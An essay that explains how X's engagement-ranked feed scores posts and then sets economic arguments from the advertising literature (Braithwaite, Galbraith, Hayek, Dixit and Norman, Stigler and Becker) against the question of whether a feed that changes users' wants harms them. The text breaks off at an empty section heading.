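# Engagement-optimising recommender systems and whether changing what users want harms them

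## How engagement ranking works and what it means to change a want

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video, or products on a shop's front page. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace the modern kind to collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which recommended to each person what people with similar records had liked. The large social platforms now rank items mostly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits.

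A feed of this sort may serve the wants its users already have, but it may also change them, so that after a year of scrolling a person wants new things. The question of whether such a change can leave someone worse off predates feeds. Economists have argued for about a century over whether advertising informs buyers or creates their wants, and philosophers have long disputed what separates manipulation from ordinary influence. Applying either debate to feeds requires knowing something about what the software does.

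### From candidates to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts from two sources, according to the documentation that X (2026) issued with a May release of the code. One source holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches the rest of the platform. A neural network turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, another network does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

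A larger model takes the user's history and each remaining post and estimates how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, and so on. It also estimates the chance of unwelcome reactions, such as pressing "not interested" or reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a fuller release in August 2026, puts the number of predictions at about sixty per post, including a forecast of how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

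$$S(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the post, *P(a | u, i)* is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a* on this post, and *w* is the weight of that action. For viewing time, the predicted number of seconds replaces the probability. The model learns the probabilities from data, and X chooses the weights.

In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, gives weights of 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of past likes or reports. X's developers added a note to the code to clarify this after some readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report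 is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would give it almost no effect on the score.

Suppose a user, Nadia, opens the app and the two posts still in contention are a chess clip and the kind of local politics post that starts arguments. The weights below are X's from August 2026, and the predictions are invented. Each cell gives the prediction followed by its contribution to the score.

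| Prediction | Weight | Chess clip | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.04 → 0.020 |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 0.01 → 0.050 | 0.06 → 0.300 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 per second | 40 → 0.160 | 25 → 0.100 |
| Chance of "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 → −0.086 | 0.003 → −0.130 |
| **Score** | | **0.174** | **0.290** |

The political post ranks first because of the reply term, although Nadia is less than half as likely to like it as the chess clip and somewhat more likely to dismiss it. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 2, the chess clip would score 0.144 and the political post 0.110, so the chess clip would rank first without any change in Nadia.

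After computing the sum, X multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, lowers the scores of the second and later posts by any one author, and spreads out similar posts. It then sorts the posts by score. According to JOPR, a single request starts with a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown. These numbers can change. By early December 2026, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had moved to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model.

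Nadia's latest actions join the history that the model uses to rank posts at her next visit, and X trains the model on the behaviour of its users in general. If she argues under the political post, the model's estimate of how likely she is to reply to similar posts rises, so she sees more of them and has more occasions to argue. The model therefore learns from behaviour that its own earlier rankings helped produce, and nobody observes how she would have responded to the posts she never saw. X explores a little by occasionally moving a little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

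Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that this loop can change users' preferences as well as their behaviour. Preferences shape what people do, but what people do also shapes their preferences, so a system that steers behaviour may over time alter preferences too. The paper is a call for research and reports no experiment, so it gives a reason to look for this effect but does not estimate its size.

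### Why platforms count behaviour

The commercial reason for ranking by engagement is advertising. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre, point out that clicks and watch time reliably indicate attention, which is what ad-funded platforms sell. Facebook and Instagram predict taps, viewing and other responses, with predictions that vary by format, while TikTok aims at time spent in the app and continued use over the following weeks and months. Subscription services instead need people to stay subscribed, and Stray and colleagues note that current designs handle such long-term outcomes poorly.

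Engagement is also practical to measure, because every scroll leaves a record, whereas few users answer surveys. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely abandoned systems that relied on users' explicit ratings because those systems were worse at predicting what users would do.

None of this shows that engagement is good for users. To conclude that, we need the idea of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose and which economists usually credit to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. On this view, if Nadia watches the chess clip when she could have watched anything else, she must prefer it. The inference is sound when she knows what the alternatives are like, chooses according to her own ranking of them, and keeps the same ranking while someone collects the data, but a feed gives grounds to doubt all three conditions.

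Cooper and Arnao illustrate the problem with a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host takes the empty bowl as a request for more, but the guest may have eaten on impulse and wanted to eat less. Watching the guest for longer will not necessarily help the host. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that an observer cannot work out both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it from behaviour alone, without some assumption about how people ought to choose. The empty bowl fits a guest who wants chips and acts rationally exactly as well as one who wants to eat less and acts irrationally. A platform that treats engagement as preference assumes that its users are like the first guest, perhaps unknowingly.

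Some evidence suggests that the assumption often fails. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study, led by Ziv Epstein, of 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers scored the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same scale, and found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users set weights on values directly. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Questionnaires have limits too. A value such as humility or hedonism is not a ranking of videos, and people misreport themselves or answer differently when the wording changes, so these findings don't establish that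 the questionnaires are right and the clicks are wrong. But the two measures do differ, and a platform that uses only one of them is choosing it over the other.

### Four reasons to watch more chess

Suppose that over three months Nadia goes from watching ten minutes of chess clips a day to watching an hour. The share of chess in what the feed offers her has stayed the same, so she isn't watching more because more of it is there. At least four things could have happened.

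Nadia may have learned something about chess videos. She had thought they were lectures for experts, and a few clips showed her that a good commentator can make a game easy to follow. She always liked contests she could follow, and now she knows that chess videos offer them. Her beliefs about the options have changed, but she still ranks what they offer in the same way. Hearing the same facts from a friend would have had the same effect.

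Her preference may instead have shifted. Economists use "preference" to mean a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. Three months ago Nadia knew what chess clips were like and ranked them below the music documentaries she watched in the evening. She has learned nothing important about either since then, but she now ranks chess first. No fact anyone could have told her in the spring would have produced the new ranking.

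A habit would feel different to Nadia. On the bus, she takes out her phone, opens the app and taps the first chess clip without considering anything else. If asked, she would still say she prefers the documentaries. Psychologists class habits as automatic motivation, as distinct from reflective motivation, which includes plans and goals. Because a cue triggers her viewing, she might well watch less if she moved the app off her home screen, even though her preferences hadn't changed.

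Then there is the lapse of self-control. It is one in the morning, Nadia wants to sleep, she knows that she wants to sleep, and she watches another clip. Unlike the habit on the bus, this involves a conflict she is aware of at the time. She regrets it at breakfast, and if the app had offered her at dinner a lock that closed it at midnight, she would have accepted. (Some economists model such cases as a struggle between an impulsive self and a planning self.)

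All four appear in the platform's data as more seconds of viewing, and all four raise the score of the next chess clip. One can also turn into another, as when a year-long habit becomes a real liking or a lapse starts a habit. Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly enough to include any process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, so the habit on the bus could count as a preference too. The narrower definition is more useful for asking about harm because it separates cases that need different remedies. Better information would not help Nadia at one in the morning, and a midnight lock would be the wrong remedy if she now simply likes chess best.

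### Advertising and nudges

Economists sorted the effects of advertising along similar lines long before feeds existed. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007), the standard survey, starts from three views. On the informative view, buyers learn from an advertisement that a product exists and what it is like, which helps them compare products and makes them more responsive to price. On the persuasive view, as summarised in the lecture slides *Advertising* (Caillaud, 2016), advertising changes buyers' tastes and creates brand loyalty and a belief in differences between products that don't really exist. On the complementary view, tastes stay fixed and buyers value the advertisement itself along with the product, for instance because it gives the product prestige. A buyer who pays more for an advertised watch would then have the same preferences as before and be getting more of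 what they want.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their book *Nudge* (2008). They used it for any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but taxing cake is not, because a tax changes the price. The order of a feed seems to qualify, since Nadia can scroll past the chess clip without paying anything. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a nudge could work through any of the four routes above. People who design nudges often defend them by saying that they influence what people do and leave every option open. Franklin and colleagues think this defence is inadequate, because a lasting change in behaviour tends to bring a change in preference.

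### When the measure moves with the want

On one common theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Three of Nadia's four cases give that theory no special difficulty. If she has only learned something, she is better at getting what she already wanted. If she is acting from habit or losing a struggle with herself, she still ranks the documentaries, or sleep, above the clips, and an observer who knew this could say that she is doing worse by that ranking.

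The theory gives three verdicts on Nadia's preference shift over the three months. In the spring she ranked documentaries first and mostly watched documentaries. In the summer she ranks chess first and mostly watches chess. She is worse off by her spring ranking, because her evenings now go to something she wanted less, and better off by her summer ranking. If welfare is measured by how far she gets whatever she wants at the time, hers has not changed, because she was watching her first choice in both seasons. More data about her viewing would not decide between these verdicts, since the disagreement is over which ranking to use.

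One could give up the theory instead. On a pleasure-based theory, whether Nadia is better off depends on whether her evenings with chess contain more enjoyment and less misery than her evenings with documentaries did. On an objective-list theory, it depends on whether her life contains more of certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. A change in her ranking does not by itself change either standard, although how much she enjoys a chess clip will depend a good deal on the taste she has acquired for it.

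## The view that manufactured wants make people worse off

Nadia loses from an hour of chess a day by her spring ranking and gains by her summer ranking. The economists who first objected to persuasive advertising faced the same disagreement and sided with the earlier ranking. On their view, a purchase benefits a buyer only if it was worth the money to her before the advertising influenced her. According to Bagwell, the persuasive view dominated economic writing on advertising in the first half of the twentieth century. Even Frank Knight, a founder of the pro-market Chicago school, complained in 1934 of a tendency "to produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants", a remark quoted at the start of Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011). If these economists were right, a feed that gives people new wants and then satisfies them may do them no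 good, however keenly they use it.

### Braithwaite's moving demand curve

Dorothea Braithwaite set out the argument in a 1928 article. She treated advertising as a selling cost, which firms incur to make buyers value a product more. Economists use a demand curve both to predict how much people will buy at each price and to measure how much each extra unit is worth to the buyer. After a persuasive campaign, the new curve still predicts purchases, but Braithwaite denied that it still measures what they are worth.

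Suppose that a single firm sells a herbal tonic and that Nadia is its typical customer. When she already has *Q* bottles in a month, she will pay at most 10 − *Q* pounds a bottle for more, and she can buy fractions of a bottle. At £6 she buys four. The firm then runs adverts showing attractive people drinking the tonic. She learns nothing from them, but her willingness to pay rises to 12 − *Q*. If the price stays at £6, she buys six bottles. By her earlier tastes the two extra bottles are worth £5 each on average, so she pays £12 for £10 worth of tonic and loses £2.

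A price cut would at least partly offset that loss, because she would pay less for the bottles she wanted anyway. With these numbers, she would break even if the price fell to about £5.53. Braithwaite showed more generally that when a monopolist's advertising shifts demand outwards, buyers gain by their earlier tastes only if the price falls, and even then the fall may be too small to help them.

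So a lot depends on how advertising affects prices. Braithwaite saw that it might lower them, since a firm that sells more can often produce more cheaply. But someone has to pay for the campaign, and she expected established brands to become hard to challenge, because a newcomer has to build a reputation to compete with one buyers already know. Advertisers answered that reputation protects buyers, because no manufacturer would risk its name on a poor product. Braithwaite thought this protection was modest. Some firms had advertised inferior goods for a quick profit, buyers judge quality badly and may stay with a bad product for years, and reliable shopkeepers already vouch for what they sell.

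Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1950 that buyers never pay for advertising separately, so no market tests whether it is worth what it costs. Any information it contains also comes from an interested party. He conceded that large advertisers had helped bring about mass production, with its lower costs, and that it was impossible to tell from theory alone which effect was larger.

Bronnenberg, Dubé and Syverson (2022), in *Marketing Investment and Intangible Brand Capital*, report that American corporations spent $354 billion on advertising in 2018, or 1.7 percent of national income. They describe the dispute between the persuasive view and its rivals as still unresolved.

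### Galbraith's demons

Braithwaite's calculation concerns one product at a time, but John Kenneth Galbraith applied the same suspicion to a whole economy. He disputed the belief that a rich country should go on producing more because its people go on wanting more. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. Anyone would applaud an effort to find him the shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every shirt stirred them to greater efforts, he might ask whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

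Galbraith thought that in modern economies the process that satisfies wants also creates them, which he called the dependence effect. When one person buys something, a neighbour comes to want it too, without anyone intending this. Firms also create wants on purpose, and budget for doing so as they budget for making the product. He took the success of advertising as evidence that the wants it creates don't matter much. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so if an advertiser can talk people into wanting something, they cannot have needed it badly.

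The remark about hunger is weak, because a diabetic without a diagnosis can urgently need insulin and not know it until someone tells her. But the main argument doesn't rely on that remark. If production creates a want and then satisfies it, the person may end up where they started, and anyone who counts the satisfaction as a gain must also count the want as a loss.

Galbraith's stated conclusion is milder than his images. He says only that one can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production, and that their welfare "may be the same". To conclude that manufactured wants make people worse off, one must also count the resources used to create and satisfy them. The shirts take labour and cloth, and the campaign takes money, all of which people might have used for something they wanted without prompting.

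### Hayek and the taste for Jane Austen

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepted that production creates wants but denied that such wants therefore matter little, since that would mean all of art matters little. He wrote that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else because we see others enjoying it. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if there were no novels. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and Hayek asked whether anyone thinks less of poetry because pupils would not have liked it without their teachers.

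This defeats any argument that moves directly from "other people gave you this want" to "satisfying it does you little good", and Galbraith argued in roughly that way. It is also a problem for Braithwaite, although Hayek doesn't mention her. Suppose a boy would pay nothing for a novel at twelve, but after six years of good teaching he buys one a month at eighteen. Judged by his tastes at twelve, each purchase is a loss. By this method, the English teacher did harm on the same evidence as the tonic firm, so the method needs something more before anyone should trust it.

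Hayek showed that the origin of a want does not determine its worth, but he did not show that every acquired want is worth having. The reader of Austen has come to enjoy something she could not enjoy before, whereas the man whose demons make him want shirts only gets back, at some expense, the peace he had before they woke him. Galbraith assumed that most advertised goods are like the shirts, while Hayek took his examples from literature and music. Neither offered a way to tell whether a particular product is more like the shirts or more like Austen's novels.

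In his other argument, Hayek distinguished two meanings of "production creates wants". He thought it obvious that people's tastes depend on what they see around them, but false that a particular producer decides what a particular consumer will want. Every producer tries to, but each competes with all the others and with the example of the consumer's friends and neighbours, which Hayek considered a much stronger influence. Many firms therefore shape the consumer's environment without coordinating, and none of them controls it. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He offered no measurements, so this part of his reply depends on how accurately he described the markets of 1961.

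He also recalled European households that went short of food to dress respectably. He wrote that such people may be misguided, but nobody could infer that they had more income than they knew how to use. This is a fair point against Galbraith's claim that the important private wants in rich countries are already satisfied. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about persuasion, since a family that skips meals to buy the right coat looks like a good example of the harm.

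### A campaign that fails by the tastes it creates

One could avoid the problem of the English teacher by judging influence according to the tastes people have afterwards, so that the young man's novels count as gains. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found that under common conditions a monopolist's advertising fails this test, even when it leaves people wanting what they bought.

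In the tonic example, suppose that a bottle costs £2 to make and the campaign costs £7 per customer. Before the campaign, the firm's profit from Nadia is (10 − *Q*)*Q* − 2*Q*, which is largest when it sells her four bottles at £6 each. It makes £4 on each bottle, or £16 in total. After the campaign, the most profitable price is £7, and Nadia buys five bottles. The firm makes £5 on each, or £25 in total, which leaves £18 after paying for the campaign. This is £2 more than before, so the firm runs the campaign.

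The price Nadia pays doesn't change society's total gain or loss, because the firm receives whatever she pays. The £7 campaign led the firm to produce one more bottle, at a cost of £2. That fifth bottle is worth £5.50 to her by her earlier tastes and £7.50 by her later ones. Society therefore loses £3.50 by the earlier tastes (5.50 − 2 − 7) and £1.50 by the later ones (7.50 − 2 − 7), so the campaign is a waste even if Nadia comes to love the tonic as much as the advertiser hoped.

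The table shows how gains and losses are distributed. Her surplus is what the bottles are worth to her minus what she pays for them.

| Tastes used to judge | Nadia's surplus before | Nadia's surplus after | Change for Nadia | Change in profit | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes, both times | £8 | £2.50 | −£5.50 | +£2 | **−£3.50** |
| Later tastes, both times | £16 | £12.50 | −£3.50 | +£2 | **−£1.50** |
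| Her tastes at the time | £8 | £12.50 | +£4.50 | +£2 | **+£6.50** |

Dixit and Norman accept either of the top two rows and reject the bottom one, for reasons given below. In the middle row, Nadia pays a pound more for each of the four bottles she would have bought anyway, which costs her £4, and she gets 50p of surplus on the fifth. The £4 goes to the firm, which gives it a reason to advertise even though the transfer doesn't make the two of them better off together. This is why a campaign can be both profitable and wasteful.

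The firm profits from any campaign that costs less than £9, but the campaign is worthwhile by the later tastes only if it costs less than £5.50, and by the earlier tastes only if it costs less than £3.50.

A campaign can be worthwhile even by the tastes it has overridden, because a monopolist's high price keeps people from buying enough. At £6 Nadia stops at four bottles, although by her earlier tastes a fifth is worth £5.50 to her and costs only £2 to make. A very cheap campaign that persuades her to buy it corrects some of the damage the price does, even though she is worse off by those tastes. Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, points out that this is the only way advertising can do good in Dixit and Norman's model.

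### The general result and its dependence on price

Schmalensee also gives a compact derivation. Let *a* be the amount of advertising, *p* the price, *q* the quantity sold and π the firm's profit. Let *v* be the value to buyers of one more unit, by whichever fixed set of tastes we are using. Welfare is the value of everything buyers get, minus what they pay, plus profit. If the firm advertises slightly more and resets its price, welfare changes at the rate

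$$\frac{dW}{da}=(v-p)\,\frac{dq}{da}-q\,\frac{dp}{da}+\frac{d\pi}{da}$$

The right-hand side adds up the buyers' gain or loss on extra units, their loss from a higher price on everything they buy, and the change in profit. A monopolist who has chosen the most profitable amount of advertising gains nothing from a small change, so *dπ/da* is zero. Judged by their later tastes, buyers have bought up to the point where the last unit is worth exactly its price, so *v* − *p* is also zero. This leaves −*q*(*dp/da*). If advertising raises the price, this term is negative, and slightly less advertising would have been better for buyers and the firm combined. Judged by the buyers' earlier tastes, *v* is below *p*, so the extra units add a further loss.

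The tonic campaign was a large step, so the surplus on the extra bottle did not vanish. A campaign a tenth the size would raise Nadia's willingness to pay by 20p. The higher price on the first four bottles would then cost her 40p instead of £4, and her surplus on the extra tonic would be half a penny instead of 50p. As the steps get smaller, the surplus becomes negligible compared with the price effect.

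Dixit and Norman extended the analysis from monopoly to markets with a few large firms and those with many firms selling slightly different products, and concluded that the case against advertising grew stronger each time. Schmalensee was less sure of the result for markets with many firms. He said he could not find an intuitive explanation for it and suspected that it depended heavily on the equations they had chosen.

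When the price does rise, buyers are sometimes worse off whichever tastes we judge by. Steedman shows this with a simple exchange between two groups. I will call them fishermen and farmers and use invented numbers.

Suppose that the fishermen hold 20 fish and the farmers 20 sacks of grain. At a price of one sack per fish, the farmers buy 8 fish and have 12 sacks left. Now the fishermen use up one fish on promotion, the farmers come to want fish more, and the price rises to a sack and a half. The farmers buy 6 fish for 9 sacks and have 11 sacks left. They now have less fish and less grain than before, while the fishermen have more of both. The farmers are worse off by any tastes on which more food is better, so no one has to decide whose tastes count. The example needs special assumptions, however. Each fisherman would rather leave promotion to the others, so either they promote fish jointly,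 through something like a trade association, or a single seller promotes it and the farmers are willing to swap grain for fish at a constant rate.

If advertising doesn't change prices, the argument from later tastes fails because every term in the formula is zero. One can still call the advertising excessive by people's earlier tastes, but Schmalensee objects that this is circular, because it assumes that advertising inflates demand beyond what people truly want and then concludes that there is too much of it. Someone who assumed that people's true tastes were those they would have after unlimited advertising could just as easily prove that there is too little.

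Bagwell reports that the evidence on how advertising affects prices is mixed. Schmalensee notes that heavily advertised brands of liquid bleach sell for much more than physically identical rivals, but that spectacles cost more than average in American states that banned opticians from advertising them. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016) estimated demand for potato chips from records of which advertisements individual consumers had seen, and simulated a ban on advertising. Firms cut their prices in the simulation, so advertising seems to keep prices up in that market. The lower prices partly offset the health benefit of the ban.

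### The missing eight pounds

In the bottom row of the table, where Nadia's position is judged by whatever tastes she has at the time, the campaign raises welfare by £6.50. The middle row shows a loss of £1.50. The whole difference of £8 comes from the four bottles she was already buying, each of which she now values £2 more highly. Dixit and Norman never count this increase because they apply the same tastes, either her earlier or her later ones, both before and after the campaign, so the value of those four bottles doesn't change.

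Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected to the omission in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*. Bagwell explains that their objection rests on the complementary view, which holds that the prestige of an advertised product can be a real benefit to the buyer. Becker and Murphy (1993) later gave that view a formal theory in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*. If the £8 is a real benefit, the campaign would be worth running at any cost up to £13.50. But the firm would spend no more than £9, because it sells every bottle at the same price and so cannot charge Nadia for all the extra pleasure she takes in the first four. On this view, monopolists may therefore advertise too little.

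Shapiro (1980), in a further comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap that remains even if one uses the later tastes throughout. Dixit and Norman's calculation works for a single consumer, or for many identical ones, but fails when a campaign affects people differently. Suppose Nadia and her neighbour Omar each want at most one bottle. Before the campaign, Nadia would pay up to £6 and Omar up to £2, so the firm charges £6 and sells only to her. After a campaign costing £5.50, she would pay up to £7 and he would pay up to £10. The firm charges £7, sells to both and makes 50p more than before.

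Dixit and Norman's method values the one bottle sold before the campaign at £10, the top of the later demand curve, as though Omar had drunk it. But Nadia drank it, and by her later tastes it was worth £7. Using that value turns a welfare loss of 50p into a gain of £2.50, because the campaign brought the tonic to Omar, who by the later tastes should have had it all along. How much this matters in practice depends on how unevenly advertising raises people's valuations. If a campaign raised everyone's valuation equally, the original result would stand.

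Fisher and McGowan's comment was published with a reply from Dixit and Norman (1979). According to Schmalensee, Dixit and Norman held that one should not count enjoyment that the advertising itself adds. *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Goddard, 1996) explains the reasoning. The demand curves before and after the campaign come from different utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of what a person wants. A surplus of £8 on one curve and a surplus of £12.50 on the other are not amounts of the same thing, so subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful answer.

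How much someone will pay for a mouthwash depends on the difference between having it and going without. An advertiser can widen that difference by making the mouthwash more pleasant to use or by making people ashamed of their breath. If either approach makes people willing to pay £2 more, the sales figures will look the same. But buyers gain something only when the mouthwash becomes more pleasant. When they have been made ashamed, they are paying to get back to where they were, like Galbraith's man and his shirts.

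So counting advertising's direct effect on buyers does not necessarily favour the advertiser. In *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Alston, Chalfant and Piggott developed a way to include this effect and applied the method to meat advertising in Australia. According to Goddard, they estimated consumers' losses at more than ten times the figure given by Dixit and Norman's method, enough to turn a net benefit for society into a net loss.

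Still, the reply to Fisher and McGowan proves less than Dixit and Norman needed. If nobody can compare enjoyment across a change in tastes, then nobody knows that the missing £8 is worth nothing, yet leaving it out of the sum assumes that it is. Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in the textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare*, choose the standard according to what the advertising did. They use the earlier tastes for pure persuasion and the later ones for information, because broccoli, for example, was good for people before they learned that it was. Where advertising gives a product an image that people value, they count the whole gain, as in the bottom row of the table. This approach is sensible, but it requires knowing which kind of influence the advertising had, which cannot be worked out from a demand curve.

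### From the tonic to a free feed

Nadia's feed is free, but an hour of chess takes up time she would otherwise have spent on something else. Braithwaite's argument applies quite easily to time as well as money. By Nadia's spring ranking, many of her extra minutes of chess would have been better spent on documentaries, and nothing like a price cut has made up for the loss.

A feed can still save people time by finding what they already want faster. If Nadia used to spend ten minutes looking for a documentary and the feed now offers her a good one in two, the eight minutes saved count as a benefit by her spring ranking. To apply Braithwaite's test to a feed, one would compare the time it saves people on their old wants with what they lose by acting on the new ones. That would require a record of the old wants, which a click log does not contain. The comparison would also have to include what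 people do outside the app. Goddard makes a similar point about meat, arguing that people with fixed incomes can buy more of one thing only by buying less of another, so measuring the effect on a single product gives a biased answer. A day has a fixed number of hours, so a study that counts Nadia's pleasure in chess but not the documentaries she gave up will be biased in the same way.

Dixit and Norman's result applies less well to the feed, because it needs a price that rises with demand. An hour on the feed takes an hour of Nadia's time however much she wants it. But a platform could show more advertisements per hour once its users had become keener, which would act like a price rise. The additional advertisements in the time she would have spent there anyway would then correspond to the extra pound on each of her first four bottles, and she could be worse off even by her new tastes. If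 the platform keeps the number of advertisements per hour the same, this argument gives someone who judges her welfare by those tastes no reason to object.

The costs differ too. The tonic firm could cancel its campaign and go on selling tonic, so it makes sense to ask whether the £7 was well spent. A feed has no separate campaign to cancel, because the same ranking that finds Nadia the documentaries she already likes may also give her a taste for chess. Advertising also pays for the feed, whereas in Dixit and Norman's model it only sells the tonic. Tremblay and Tremblay count the funding of television and radio as a benefit of advertising to third parties, and Bagwell notes that programmes may compensate viewers for the advertisements they sit through. Anyone adding up the harm from an ad-funded feed has to subtract the value of the posts and messages that the advertisements pay for.

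Hayek's argument about power looks weaker for feeds than it did for shops. It relied on many firms competing for the consumer's attention without coordinating, so that none of them controls what she sees. A recommender system coordinates them through a single ranking that decides which of their offerings each user sees. This is closer to the power that Hayek said would give Galbraith's argument some merit, though Nadia still has friends, other apps and a life away from her phone. It also differs from the deliberate control Hayek had in mind. The tonic firm tries to make her want tonic, but a company that ranks its feed by engagement earns as much from her taste for arguments as from her taste for chess, so the feed could change what she wants without anyone having decided what that should be.

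## The view that influence on wants is no special harm

Braithwaite, Galbraith, and Dixit and Norman all assumed that persuasion changes people's tastes. The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker thought that economists who attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste stop looking for an explanation too early. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed treating tastes as fixed and much the same in everybody, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge or skill. If they were right, Nadia's feed can't harm her by changing what she wants, because it never does so. It can still mislead her or waste her time, but a critic can make those complaints without a theory of manufactured wants.

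### Getting better at watching chess

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explained the same fact with constant tastes. On their theory, what people want is not the concert itself but the appreciation they get from it, which they produce out of listening time and skill:

$$M_j=M(t_j,S_j),\qquad S_j=h(M_{j-1},M_{j-2},\dots,E_j)$$

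Here *M* is the appreciation a listener gets in period *j*, *t* is the time spent listening, *S* is the listener's skill and *E* is education. Skill grows with past appreciation, so each evening of music makes later evenings more rewarding. A given amount of appreciation then takes fewer hours, so people seek more of it, just as they buy more of a good when its price falls.

Nadia's summer of chess fits this pattern. Suppose that in spring an hour of documentaries gave her six units of enjoyment and an hour of chess gave her four. By summer she can spot a sacrifice before the commentator points it out, and an hour of chess gives her eight. A unit of enjoyment from chess used to take her fifteen minutes and now takes seven and a half, while one from documentaries still takes ten, so she switches to chess. She has always preferred more enjoyment to less, and by that ranking she is better off.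 On this theory, that ranking is more basic than any ranking of videos, so her spring and summer rankings of videos don't really conflict. Growing skill would also explain the difference between Hayek's reader of Jane Austen and Galbraith's man with his shirts.

Past use of some goods, however, lowers what people get from them later. Stigler and Becker used the example of heroin, which people take to produce euphoria. Each dose makes euphoria harder to produce later, so users who are unwilling to go without it take more heroin and get less euphoria. Arguments on a feed could work the same way. Suppose ten minutes of arguing about local politics gives Nadia five units of excitement in spring. By summer the insults are familiar, and she argues for twenty minutes to get four. The platform records that her time has doubled and selects more arguments to show her.

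Nadia's viewing therefore rises in the same way for chess and for arguments, although her tastes are constant in both cases. Stigler and Becker thought that people's responses to price could distinguish such cases. When the same enjoyment takes less time to get, people spend more time on it only if they are quite sensitive to its price. When it takes more time to get, they spend more time on it only if they are quite insensitive. So if the app added a ten-second delay before every clip, a large drop in viewing would suggest that Nadia had been getting better at enjoying the clips, and a small drop would suggest that they had been giving her less enjoyment. This is a problem for a platform that treats continued viewing despite obstacles as the surest sign of liking. But the inference depends on the theory being true, because someone who had simply come to love chess might also put up with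 the delay.

Stigler and Becker said that "harmful" addiction, in their sense, is not necessarily unwise. If users correctly foresee the later ill effects of heroin and take it anyway, preventing them makes them worse off by their own ranking. But a new user of a feed has no good way of knowing what a year of it will do to her enjoyment of other things. If she guesses wrong, her mistake harms her even though her tastes never changed.

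They also had an explanation for habits like Nadia's on the bus. Comparing options takes time, so people can sensibly search occasionally and repeat their last choice in between, especially when searching takes a lot of effort relative to the value of the purchase and the results stay useful for a long time. Finding a good documentary might take eight minutes of a fifteen-minute journey. But this defends her habit only while the first chess clip is still about as good as it was when she last compared it with anything.

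Their treatment of advertising is similar. The tonic firm's customers buy bottles to get, say, vigour. If a campaign persuades Nadia that each bottle contains a fifth more vigour than she had thought, a £6 bottle now seems to provide vigour at £5 a unit, and she buys more. Her demand for vigour has not changed. But Stigler and Becker specified that the knowledge an advertisement supplies may be "real or fancied". If the tonic does nothing, Nadia is paying for vigour she does not get. Under their theory, persuasive advertising can still harm people, but by giving them false beliefs rather than by changing what they want.

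They also offered no evidence that tastes never change. They wrote that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it helped to explain. That is a reasonable way to choose an economic model, but it doesn't tell us what happened to Nadia. We can describe any change of taste as a gain in skill if "skill" may mean whatever makes a person enjoy the thing more. The theory has content in her case only if there is some separate sign of the skill, such as her being able to follow faster games than she could in spring.

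### Would anyone pay to see it?

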